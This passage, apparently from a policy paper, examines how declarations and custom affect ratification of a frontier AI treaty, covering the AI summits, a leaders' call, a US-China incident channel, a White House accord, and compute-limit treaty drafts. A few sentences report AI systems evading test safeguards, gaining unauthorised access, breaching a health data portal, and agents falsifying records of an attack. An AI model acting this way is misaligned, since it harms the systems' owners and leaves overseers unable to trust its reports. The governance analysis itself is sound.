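Spilker and Koubi also measured something close to K. Countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority had odds of ratifying about a third lower, while requiring only a simple majority made no clear difference. Where K is this high, a treaty must offer much more than existing custom to be worth the effort. The strongest influence they found was the number of countries that had already joined. An increase from the lowest number to the highest raised a country's yearly chance of ratifying by about ten percentage points.

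However, countries help write treaties, so whether they face a hard or soft one is not random. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, found that global environmental treaties with a larger share of democratic members were less likely to be hard. They argue that elected leaders avoid strict terms because voters may punish them for breaking a treaty. As with declarations, governments may choose a soft text because they are already reluctant to be bound, rather than becoming reluctant because the text is soft.

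Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree*, concluded that vague treaties attract fewer ratifications, which seems to contradict Spilker and Koubi. They studied five agreements on the ozone layer and the climate from 1980 to 2018 and scored each on six criteria, such as whether it set numerical targets and sanctions.

Their explanation is that joining a vague treaty commits a country to little, but a country that can easily comply may want a precise one because it would hold other countries to a higher standard. Some governments might value a treaty for the same reason when custom is vague. For example, a country that already takes great care around dams in wartime would gain if its neighbours accepted the more exact rule in Protocol I.

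The statistical result is much less convincing. Kassab and Zaki gave each country a treaty's vagueness score if it had ratified the treaty and zero if it had not. They then used this score to explain whether the country had ratified. Because the score already depends on ratification, the calculation alone could have produced the result. Nearly every country has also joined all five agreements, which leaves little to explain except timing. Spilker and Koubi's finding, from 220 treaties, deserves much more weight.

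### How a study could isolate the effect

These studies examine war, treaty terms and domestic politics. They do not examine whether a customary or non-binding norm already covered a treaty's rules, though their methods could be adapted to include this.

A researcher could start with Spilker and Koubi's arrangement of the data, in which each observation is one treaty, one country and one year, and add a variable for custom. Call it N. It would be zero until an authoritative source recognised the treaty's main rules as custom, and one afterwards. A simple version of the model would be

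log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βN + δ(N × C) + controls

where p is the chance that the state ratifies that year, and C measures how burdensome the treaty would be for it without custom. C could reflect, for example, whether the state still owned weapons that the treaty banned. The coefficient β gives the effect of custom on a state for which the treaty is no burden, and δ shows how that effect changes as the burden rises. Bethlehem's argument implies that β is negative, and Henckaerts's that δ is positive.

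A study that estimated only the average effect of custom might miss both effects. Suppose β is −0.4 and δ is 0.2. For a state with a low burden (C = 1), the two terms add up to −0.2, so custom reduces the odds of ratifying by 18 per cent. For a state with a high burden (C = 4), they add up to +0.4, so custom raises the odds by 49 per cent. In a group with an average burden of 2, these effects could cancel out, and custom would appear to make no difference.

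The main difficulty is that slow ratification can lead lawyers to rely on custom, as it did with the Protocols. Researchers would therefore do better to use the dates of court judgments such as *Tadić* than the gradual growth of practice, because governments did not choose those dates and could not easily predict them. The judgment would need to cover some treaties and not others, so that researchers could use the others to estimate what would have happened without it.

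Protocol I and the landmine convention do not offer a fair comparison, even though the ICRC study listed many principles of the first as customary law and left out the landmine ban. By 2005, when the study appeared, Protocol I had been open for almost 28 years. States could join the landmine convention only from 1997, and they did so in a rush that was bound to slow down by 2005. A fair comparison would use treaties of a similar age, or compare treaties at the same number of years after they opened.

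A study would also need to account for recent wars, changes of government, and how many neighbours had joined. Where a state joins two treaties on the same day, the researcher should count that as one decision. Treaties also differ in how much of their content is custom, so scoring each provision would be better than using a single yes-or-no variable. Provisions that governments had objected to should get more weight.

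A government's beliefs about custom are harder to measure. Military manuals and court decisions could show which rules a state accepts, but a government may accept a rule as custom because it has already decided against the treaty. The United States did this with parts of Protocol I. The study should therefore first report a judgment's effect on all non-parties, then separately report its effect on those that accepted it.

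A study would need a separate variable for declarations. Governments choose whether to endorse them, so a researcher should compare similar subjects with and without a declaration, where the reason for the difference was unrelated to how much governments wanted a treaty.

The Protocols alone provide too few cases for a statistical test, which would need dozens of treaties. If each of the 31 non-parties of 2005 had a 30 per cent chance of joining Protocol I within ten years, we would expect about nine to join, but any number from about four to 14 would be unsurprising. If custom had cut that chance to 20 per cent, we would expect about six to join, and we could not detect the reduction from the count.

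For the Protocols, reading what governments told their parliaments may be more practical. Ministers who propose a treaty often have to explain what it would change, and the record would show whether they called it safe because its rules were already custom. Governments that decide not to ratify seldom have to explain why, so this search would find evidence for Henckaerts's view more easily than for Bethlehem's.

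## Non-binding norms and treaty proposals on frontier AI

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of declarations on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No treaty in force limits how anyone develops such models. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it has only one ratification, and its drafters were mainly concerned with human rights. Several researchers have drafted stricter treaties, but no government has adopted them.

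### The summit declarations

The first declaration came from Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They pledged to study the risks together and to develop their own policies on testing and transparency, but set no limit on what a company could build.

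In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further and agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping an amateur make a chemical weapon. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

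The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from catastrophic risk. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about the subject. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

Both powers endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasted Bletchley's emphasis on safety with New Delhi's support for "industry-led voluntary measures". It considered the New Delhi approach close to the Trump administration's position.

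The first and last of the four texts are therefore the only ones that both the United States and China have endorsed. The Bletchley text recognised a danger without specifying what governments must do about it, and the New Delhi text called for little that companies were not already offering. At the military AI summits, the two powers likewise stopped endorsing the texts as they became more detailed.

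### The leaders' call and the US-China channel

In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), after AI systems evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its 22 signers came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

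The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa signed the call, but Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not. Others could still endorse it. The call is more demanding than any of the summit texts, but most of its signers govern countries with no leading AI developer, so they were largely asking for restrictions on other countries' companies.

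That same week, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026), the published information did not specify the channel's format, the institutions involved or the response procedures.

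In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and China would each still need domestic rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Another analyst, Kyle Chan, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Nothing published so far obliges either government to use the channel, whereas the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires its parties to notify others.

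The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. His treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained this. An oral understanding like this can matter politically, but other states would struggle to prove its terms, let alone rely on them.

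### The White House accord with companies

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington summit ended, Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signers' description of four layers of controls. They said a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the rest. They added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

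Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms left companies to police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The wording is weak even for a voluntary text. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies pointed out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They used "will" just once, when promising to meet regularly and set standards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, was more favourable, and thought that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that broke their public promises and that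 American courts might come to treat the controls as the industry's standard of care.

Cato called that second possibility "legal custom", but it is a matter of American law, not customary international law. The accord isn't soft law between states either, because only one government signed it and that government made no promise to any other. It binds the companies politically. The International Law Commission does not count companies' conduct as state practice, though it may count what governments do in response. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, that would be American practice on auditing frontier models, but it would not show that the United States thought international law required the audits.

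### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess and reduce risks, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected.

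The convention leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but a party may choose how to deal with other companies. National defence is outside its scope, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. A company training a powerful model in its own data centre may therefore fall outside the convention until it tests the model in a way that could affect people's rights.

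The parties have already made different choices about companies. When it signed, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures".

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. The United States signed under President Biden on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. China has not signed. The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May 2026.

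The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and cannot enter into force until at least three months after that. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. Even if enough governments had ratified in December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027. Until it enters into force, it binds nobody, and signatories such as the United States owe at most the limited duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

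### Proposals for a treaty

At the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that usually sets out general principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution with some of the IAEA's functions. He wanted testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, but thought it was too late to ask for a halt. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

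Researchers have proposed much more specific treaties. Most would regulate a model according to its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulations have generally set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order that Trump has since revoked required reports above 10²⁶.

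Drafters favour compute thresholds because large amounts of compute require many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But compute is a rough measure of danger, and better algorithms let companies build more capable models with the same amount. Several proposals would therefore have governments revise the threshold at least once a year.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty under which developers could train a model above the threshold if they passed audits of the model, their information security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project whose risks it found unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet design tests that reliably show a model to be safe, which is one weakness of the proposal.

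The strictest detailed draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

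Governments would also have to find and track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. This suggests that the chip limit would do much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the approval requirement.

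Since algorithms could improve even if compute did not, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. States that stayed out could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

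Such a treaty would need a way to end, because most supporters want to delay advanced AI rather than ban it permanently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. A party could then respond if a state outside the treaty started to catch up. States could not withdraw from a customary limit on training in this way.

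The table compares these drafts with the non-binding texts.

| Subject | Non-binding texts | Treaty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits | The leaders' call asks for mandatory testing, and the White House accord recommends outside auditors | Compulsory audits above a compute threshold (Scholefield and colleagues) |
| Stopping a dangerous project | Companies promised at Seoul to stop if they could not control the risks | Safety institutes could order a pause (Scholefield and colleagues) |
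| Maximum training compute | None | 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) |
| Location and use of chips | None | Tracking and inspection (Scher and colleagues) |
| Research on algorithms | None | Restrictions on some research (Scher and colleagues) |

The non-binding texts overlap with the milder draft much more than with the stricter one. They contain nothing like the chip inspections or the ban on large training runs, which governments would probably find hardest to accept.

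### What Washington and Beijing want

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control of AI. A year later, before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

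American policy at home has been similar. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as voluntary and focused on security and adoption. It also reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on "AI opportunity" that June. The signatories wanted an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). The United States does make soft law on AI, but it prefers texts that encourage development.

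China is friendlier to international institutions. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which Chinese officials present as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by the end of a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi said in Washington that AI should always be under human control, but China did not sign the leaders' call, and Trump claimed that Beijing also wanted to leave AI as it was. China's support for a new organisation does not mean it would support a limit on training, which might stop Chinese companies before they had caught up with American ones.

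### Whether any frontier AI norm is custom

The strongest candidate for a customary rule is probably a duty to ensure that companies test frontier models for serious dangers before release, because governments and companies have endorsed some version of this since the Bletchley summit.

State practice on testing is limited and inconsistent. The EU requires companies to evaluate models that it classes as posing systemic risk. China requires a security assessment before companies offer many generative AI services to the public, but its rules mostly concern the content these services produce. The US government relies on voluntary agreements. Most other countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have had little opportunity to contribute practice.

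States' inaction is also weak evidence of a customary rule against building frontier models. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that states' failure to prosecute foreign sailors for collisions at sea could create a custom only if they had abstained because they felt a duty to do so. Hardly any state has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but most of the others lack the chips or the money, so their inaction doesn't show that they feel such a duty.

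There is even less evidence of *opinio juris*. The summit texts are political statements, and the American executive order disclaims the kind of requirement a customary duty would presumably impose. The leaders' call comes closest, because its signers wanted testing to be mandatory. But they asked for new measures, which suggests they did not think the law already required them. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but the EU has not claimed that other states must pass similar laws.

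The positions of the United States and China would probably be decisive for now. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI reported by Tanner and colleagues. Both countries would be specially affected by a rule on training frontier models. Such a rule can hardly be general practice if the United States, with three-quarters of that computing power, treats it as optional.

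Other countries could also claim to be specially affected, because they may suffer the consequences. VOA reports, for example, that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If enough such states protested that another government had breached its legal duties by failing to control a model, they would supply *opinio juris*, which the present declarations lack. The United States could then become a persistent objector. It has so far rejected international control in general, so it would probably have to object more specifically as a rule took shape.

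Custom can form quickly when only a few states have the relevant technology. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, other governments did not protest when satellites passed over their territory, and within about a decade they had accepted freedom of passage in outer space. If the United States and China both made pre-release testing of frontier AI models compulsory, said that international law required it, and no other state objected, a customary rule might follow within a few years. The two countries have not even agreed on which incidents to report to each other.

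### General international law that applies already

States can already hold each other responsible for some harm that AI causes, without AI-specific custom. A state that uses an AI system to attack another country's power grid is subject to the same law as one that uses human hackers. If a company's system causes the damage by accident, the company's conduct is not normally attributable to the state where it is based, but that state may have breached a duty of its own.

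In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court found Albania liable because it must have known about mines in its waters and had not warned the British warships that struck them. By analogy, a government that learned that a model in one of its laboratories was attacking a foreign hospital would have to warn the other government and take reasonable steps to stop the attack. Some governments doubt that this duty applies in full to cyber operations, and the version in the UN's 2015 norms on cyberspace is only voluntary.

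Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law, a source of law separate from treaties and custom. Human rights law also requires states to protect life against threats from private actors. Druzin and colleagues combine the two to conclude that governments cannot wait for scientists to agree on the probability of extinction before acting.

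The legal status of precaution is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it custom. A government that invoked precaution as a general principle would not need to prove state practice and *opinio juris* for AI, but other governments would still have to accept that the principle exists and that it covers AI, which poses a different kind of danger from the environmental ones for which they developed it.

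Even if they did, the duty to protect life would probably be a duty to take reasonable measures. The American government could point to its voluntary access scheme and the EU to its AI Act, and a court would have to decide whether either was enough. The court would find it much harder to derive a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or an inspector's right to enter a data centre, from such a general duty.

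## Whether the same effect would hold for a frontier AI treaty

No customary rule yet requires governments to test or limit frontier models, so custom can neither replace a treaty on them nor make one easier to join. Declarations, company pledges and national laws might do either. How much they matter depends on what the treaty contains. A treaty that repeated the summit principles would give governments little new, while one that limited development would give each government some assurance that its rivals were limiting it too, which no declaration has provided.

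### Two treaties in the model

The earlier model, in which a state ratifies if the net value of ratifying is positive, gives different results for two possible treaties. A principles treaty would require each party to make its companies test models before release and to report serious incidents, without inspections. A limits treaty would cap training compute, track AI chips and put inspectors in data centres. All the numbers are illustrative.

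| | Principles treaty | Limits treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of joining (B) | 6 | 30 |
| Cost of the obligations (C) | 2 | 20 |
| Cost of the ratification process (K) | 3 | 5 |
| Share of B that a declaration supplies (s) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Net value without a declaration | +1 | +5 |
| Net value with a declaration | −2.6 | +2 |
| Net value if following the declaration also lowers C | −1.6 (C falls to 1) | +6 (C falls to 16) |

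The declaration stops this state from joining the principles treaty. Even if preparation reduced C to zero, the remaining 2.4 units of benefit would not cover the 3 units of trouble involved in ratifying (K). A country with an easier procedure might still join, since with K and C both at 1 the net value is +0.4. Many countries could therefore ratify a principles treaty even if the United States, where K is high, did not.

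The limits treaty is still worth ratifying after the declaration, but its value depends heavily on whether the other leading AI power joins and complies. Suppose 25 of the 30 units come from that rival's restraint, and let *v* be the probability that it joins and complies. Then B is 5 + 25*v*, and without a declaration the state should ratify only if *v* is above 0.8. A declaration that supplies 3 of the units raises this threshold to 0.92. If voluntary audits have also cut C by 4 units, the threshold falls to 0.76. A rise in *v* from 0.7 to 0.95 would add 6.25 units to B, about twice what the declaration takes away.

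Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues, without the numbers, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Inspectors could provide some of that confidence. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, it would be extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run from inspectors who could question employees and examine the hardware. If this assessment is too optimistic, *v* stays low and neither power joins, regardless of any declarations they have signed.

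### Whether a declaration could restrain a race

The low value of *s* for the limits treaty is based on the assumption that an unverified promise would not change what either power does. Lee describes the two countries' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so a declaration has no effect.

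The answer changes if racing alone is very dangerous. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. One way to reach that conclusion is to suppose that a country racing alone may lose control of what it builds, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. If *v* is now the probability that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 3*v* and racing is worth 2*v* + (1 − *v*), so restraint is better whenever *v* is above one half.

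In that situation, a declaration could help persuade each government that the other would probably hold back, and could provide much more of the limits treaty's benefit. It would then be the strongest substitute for the treaty when governments took the danger most seriously. But governments that worried would probably also want inspectors, since a government would gain nothing by holding back if the other did not.

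Neither the US nor the Chinese government acts as if it sees the problem this way. Trump wants to leave AI where it is. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to pace frontier development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

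### Which effects carry over

Substitution applies most clearly to a treaty on testing and audits, because the White House accord already recommends outside auditors. How much benefit the accord supplies is less clear. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise companies and does not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test. A government's estimate of *s* will therefore depend on whether it expects companies to keep their word, and will be near zero if it doesn't and high if it does.

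Existing norms reduce the burden of ratifying a frontier AI treaty less than they did for the Additional Protocols. Henckaerts's argument relied on a legal duty that bound states even if they did not ratify, and the nearest equivalent for AI is national law. A treaty requiring testing would add little burden for the EU, whose AI Act already requires evaluations, and it would hold foreign companies to a similar standard. Voluntary pledges reduce the burden less than national law does. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that nine of twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution. They have no common benchmark, so a treaty would make many of them change what they measure.

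Selective acceptance would also work differently for an AI treaty. The United States could accept the parts of Protocol I it liked as custom because the rules were separable. A limit on training can't be divided this way, because Washington would want it to apply to China, and China would agree only if it also applied to the United States. With a principles treaty, a powerful state can pick what it likes, as the United States did when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the leaders' call. Picking principles gives the state an answer to critics but, unlike accepting rules as custom, no legal claim against anyone else.

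Work on declarations could take officials' time away from a treaty. The next AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers use the summit to set clear red lines for frontier development. Officials who spend that spring negotiating a communiqué will not be drafting a treaty, though they might be able to reuse some of the wording. This probably matters little while so few governments want to negotiate a treaty.

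Rival instruments are a greater danger. Powerful states disagree about AI and have a choice of organisations, which are Shaffer and Pollack's two conditions for rival instruments. China now has its World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States has its partnership on AI opportunity. A government under pressure to accept limits could point to having joined either one instead, as campaigners feared would happen with the cluster munitions protocol, though neither would help a government that wanted its rival inspected.

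Soft law would probably help most with a treaty on reporting AI incidents. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) argues that narrow agreements on specific problems give governments less to bargain over than one broad AI treaty would. The new US-China channel could produce agreed definitions and working contacts, much as the IAEA's guidelines did before Chernobyl. However, AI incidents may be harder for others to detect than nuclear accidents. Swedish workers could measure Soviet radiation, but the OpenAI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform in 2026 found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. If governments and companies can hide AI incidents more easily, a voluntary channel would achieve less, so a binding duty to report, backed by audits, would add more.

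### What differs from humanitarian law

The studies of ratification found that states are more likely to join a treaty when many others have. But a treaty limiting frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, even if a hundred other states ratified it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. The Brussels Times adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States, so a limit now would take effect just as that advantage began to matter.

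Other countries have influence through the supply chain. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, Germany makes optical equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply chip-making materials. Taiwan would be hard to include in a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing would object to its joining a UN convention. A less formal body could admit it as a "jurisdiction", as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering has done.

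**Companies do the work that a frontier AI treaty would regulate.** An army belongs to the state that ratifies the Protocols, whereas an AI treaty would reach most developers only through national law. Companies can adopt the treaty's rules before any government ratifies it, but they are least likely to do so where the rules are costly. Homeland Security Newswire noted that the White House accord does not change companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. A company that slows down alone loses customers, which may be one reason the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Amodei's call, although those of Meta and Nvidia resisted it. Company pledges are therefore a fair substitute for a treaty that sets out principles, but a poor one for a treaty that imposes limits.

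**National law can be a substitute too.** ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held each model back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. On this view, the United States could regulate without a treaty. That would reduce its incentive to ratify one, and national law has an advantage over custom as a substitute because a government can write it to suit itself.

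The argument is more persuasive for delays in releasing models than for limits on building them. ChinaTalk expects that limiting compute or methods would erase much of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Lee thinks the lead is already tiny, citing a Stanford index on which the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. A benchmark score and a lag in months measure different things, but a president who believed Lee would be much less willing to regulate alone. American rules would also not stop China from eventually building a dangerous model.

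American AI regulation has so far been improvised. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. If a treaty's benefit is to reassure the other side, measures that a president can reverse in a month are a poor substitute, because China could hardly treat them as a lasting commitment.

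**Capabilities change within months.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If growth continued at that rate and a treaty took three years to enter into force, training runs would by then be about 90 times larger than those its negotiators had in mind. Any delay that a declaration caused would therefore do more harm than a similar delay to Protocol I, whose rules on protecting civilians have become outdated slowly. Rapid growth also favours soft law, since governments can update a declaration or a standard without another round of ratifications. A treaty could keep up only if its parties could revise its compute threshold without ratifying each change.

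**The Senate makes ratification hard.** A president who cannot get two-thirds of the Senate may still be able to join some agreements, either with a simple majority in both houses of Congress or on his own authority if existing law is enough to carry the agreement out. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

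This shortcut might work for a principles treaty. If K fell to zero in the earlier example, with C at 1, the net value would be +1.4 and the United States could join despite the declaration. A limits treaty would still need Congress, because the government would need new powers over companies. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States agrees to significant limits on its armaments, and armaments might include military AI. China would also have good reason to prefer a commitment that the next president would find harder to abandon.

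### The case that soft law prepares a treaty

In a 2024 paper that Scholefield and colleagues review, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect short-term progress to consist of declarations of principle and other non-binding agreements, which could lead to binding ones later. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pause large training runs, likewise see soft law as transitional. In the route the Korea Times describes, companies make pledges to one another and accept independent evaluation, and governments then turn these practices into binding rules enforced by an international body.

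This worked for dangerous chemicals, where a voluntary procedure led to the Rotterdam Convention. Small agreements may also build trust. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recommends starting with military restraints that each side would want to observe anyway, such as a direct line for alerts raised by automated systems, because each time both sides comply, they add to a record of cooperation. In the model, such a record would raise *v*.

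This argument holds only if the practice resembles the treaty. Sharing incident reports does little to prepare governments for inspectors in their data centres. Cooperation that suits both sides is also weak evidence that either would keep a promise that went against its interests. Such preparation can also take many years. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that the UN's expert talks on norms for cyber operations began in 2004 and still have not produced binding rules. It concludes that a consensus process lasting a decade cannot keep up with AI.

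### The case that soft law delays one

Ullah and Sohail (2025) argue in *Regulating AI Across Borders* that soft law fails to regulate AI and also "actively entrenches barriers to consensus on a binding treaty". They say that states that rely on voluntary codes tend to resist binding commitments, and that powerful companies cite the flexibility of soft law to avoid stricter duties. Soft law also lets both states and companies choose the rules that suit them. For example, a company can announce that it follows the voluntary principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and avoid places with stricter law.

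Recent events offer some support for the view that non-binding norms reduce the incentive to ratify a treaty. Within weeks of the leaders' call for mandatory testing, the White House had an accord in which companies endorsed audits but were not required to undergo them. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes American AI governance as the work of presidents and company executives, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". A senator asked to support a treaty on audits can now answer that the companies have already agreed to them.

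But the accord is unlikely to have created American opposition to a treaty, because Kratsios had rejected international control of AI a year earlier. Ullah and Sohail themselves list several other obstacles, including rivalry between the United States and China, disagreement about human rights, company lobbying and the lack of an agreed definition of AI. States that dislike binding rules will tend to rely on voluntary codes and resist treaties, so a correlation between the two does not show that the codes cause the resistance. The EU has endorsed every summit declaration since Bletchley and still supports binding law.

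The argument is stronger for undecided governments. India, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration but has not signed the leaders' call. If such a government came to see voluntary measures as enough, treaty supporters would lose a vote and a large market, even if the US and Chinese positions had not changed.

### The case that there is little incentive to lose

If neither leading power would join a limits treaty now, soft law cannot make them much less likely to join. Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that there was little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, at least at present. In the model, a state whose rival stays out gains 5 units from the limits treaty and loses 25, for a net of −20. A declaration lowers this by another 3, which makes no practical difference.

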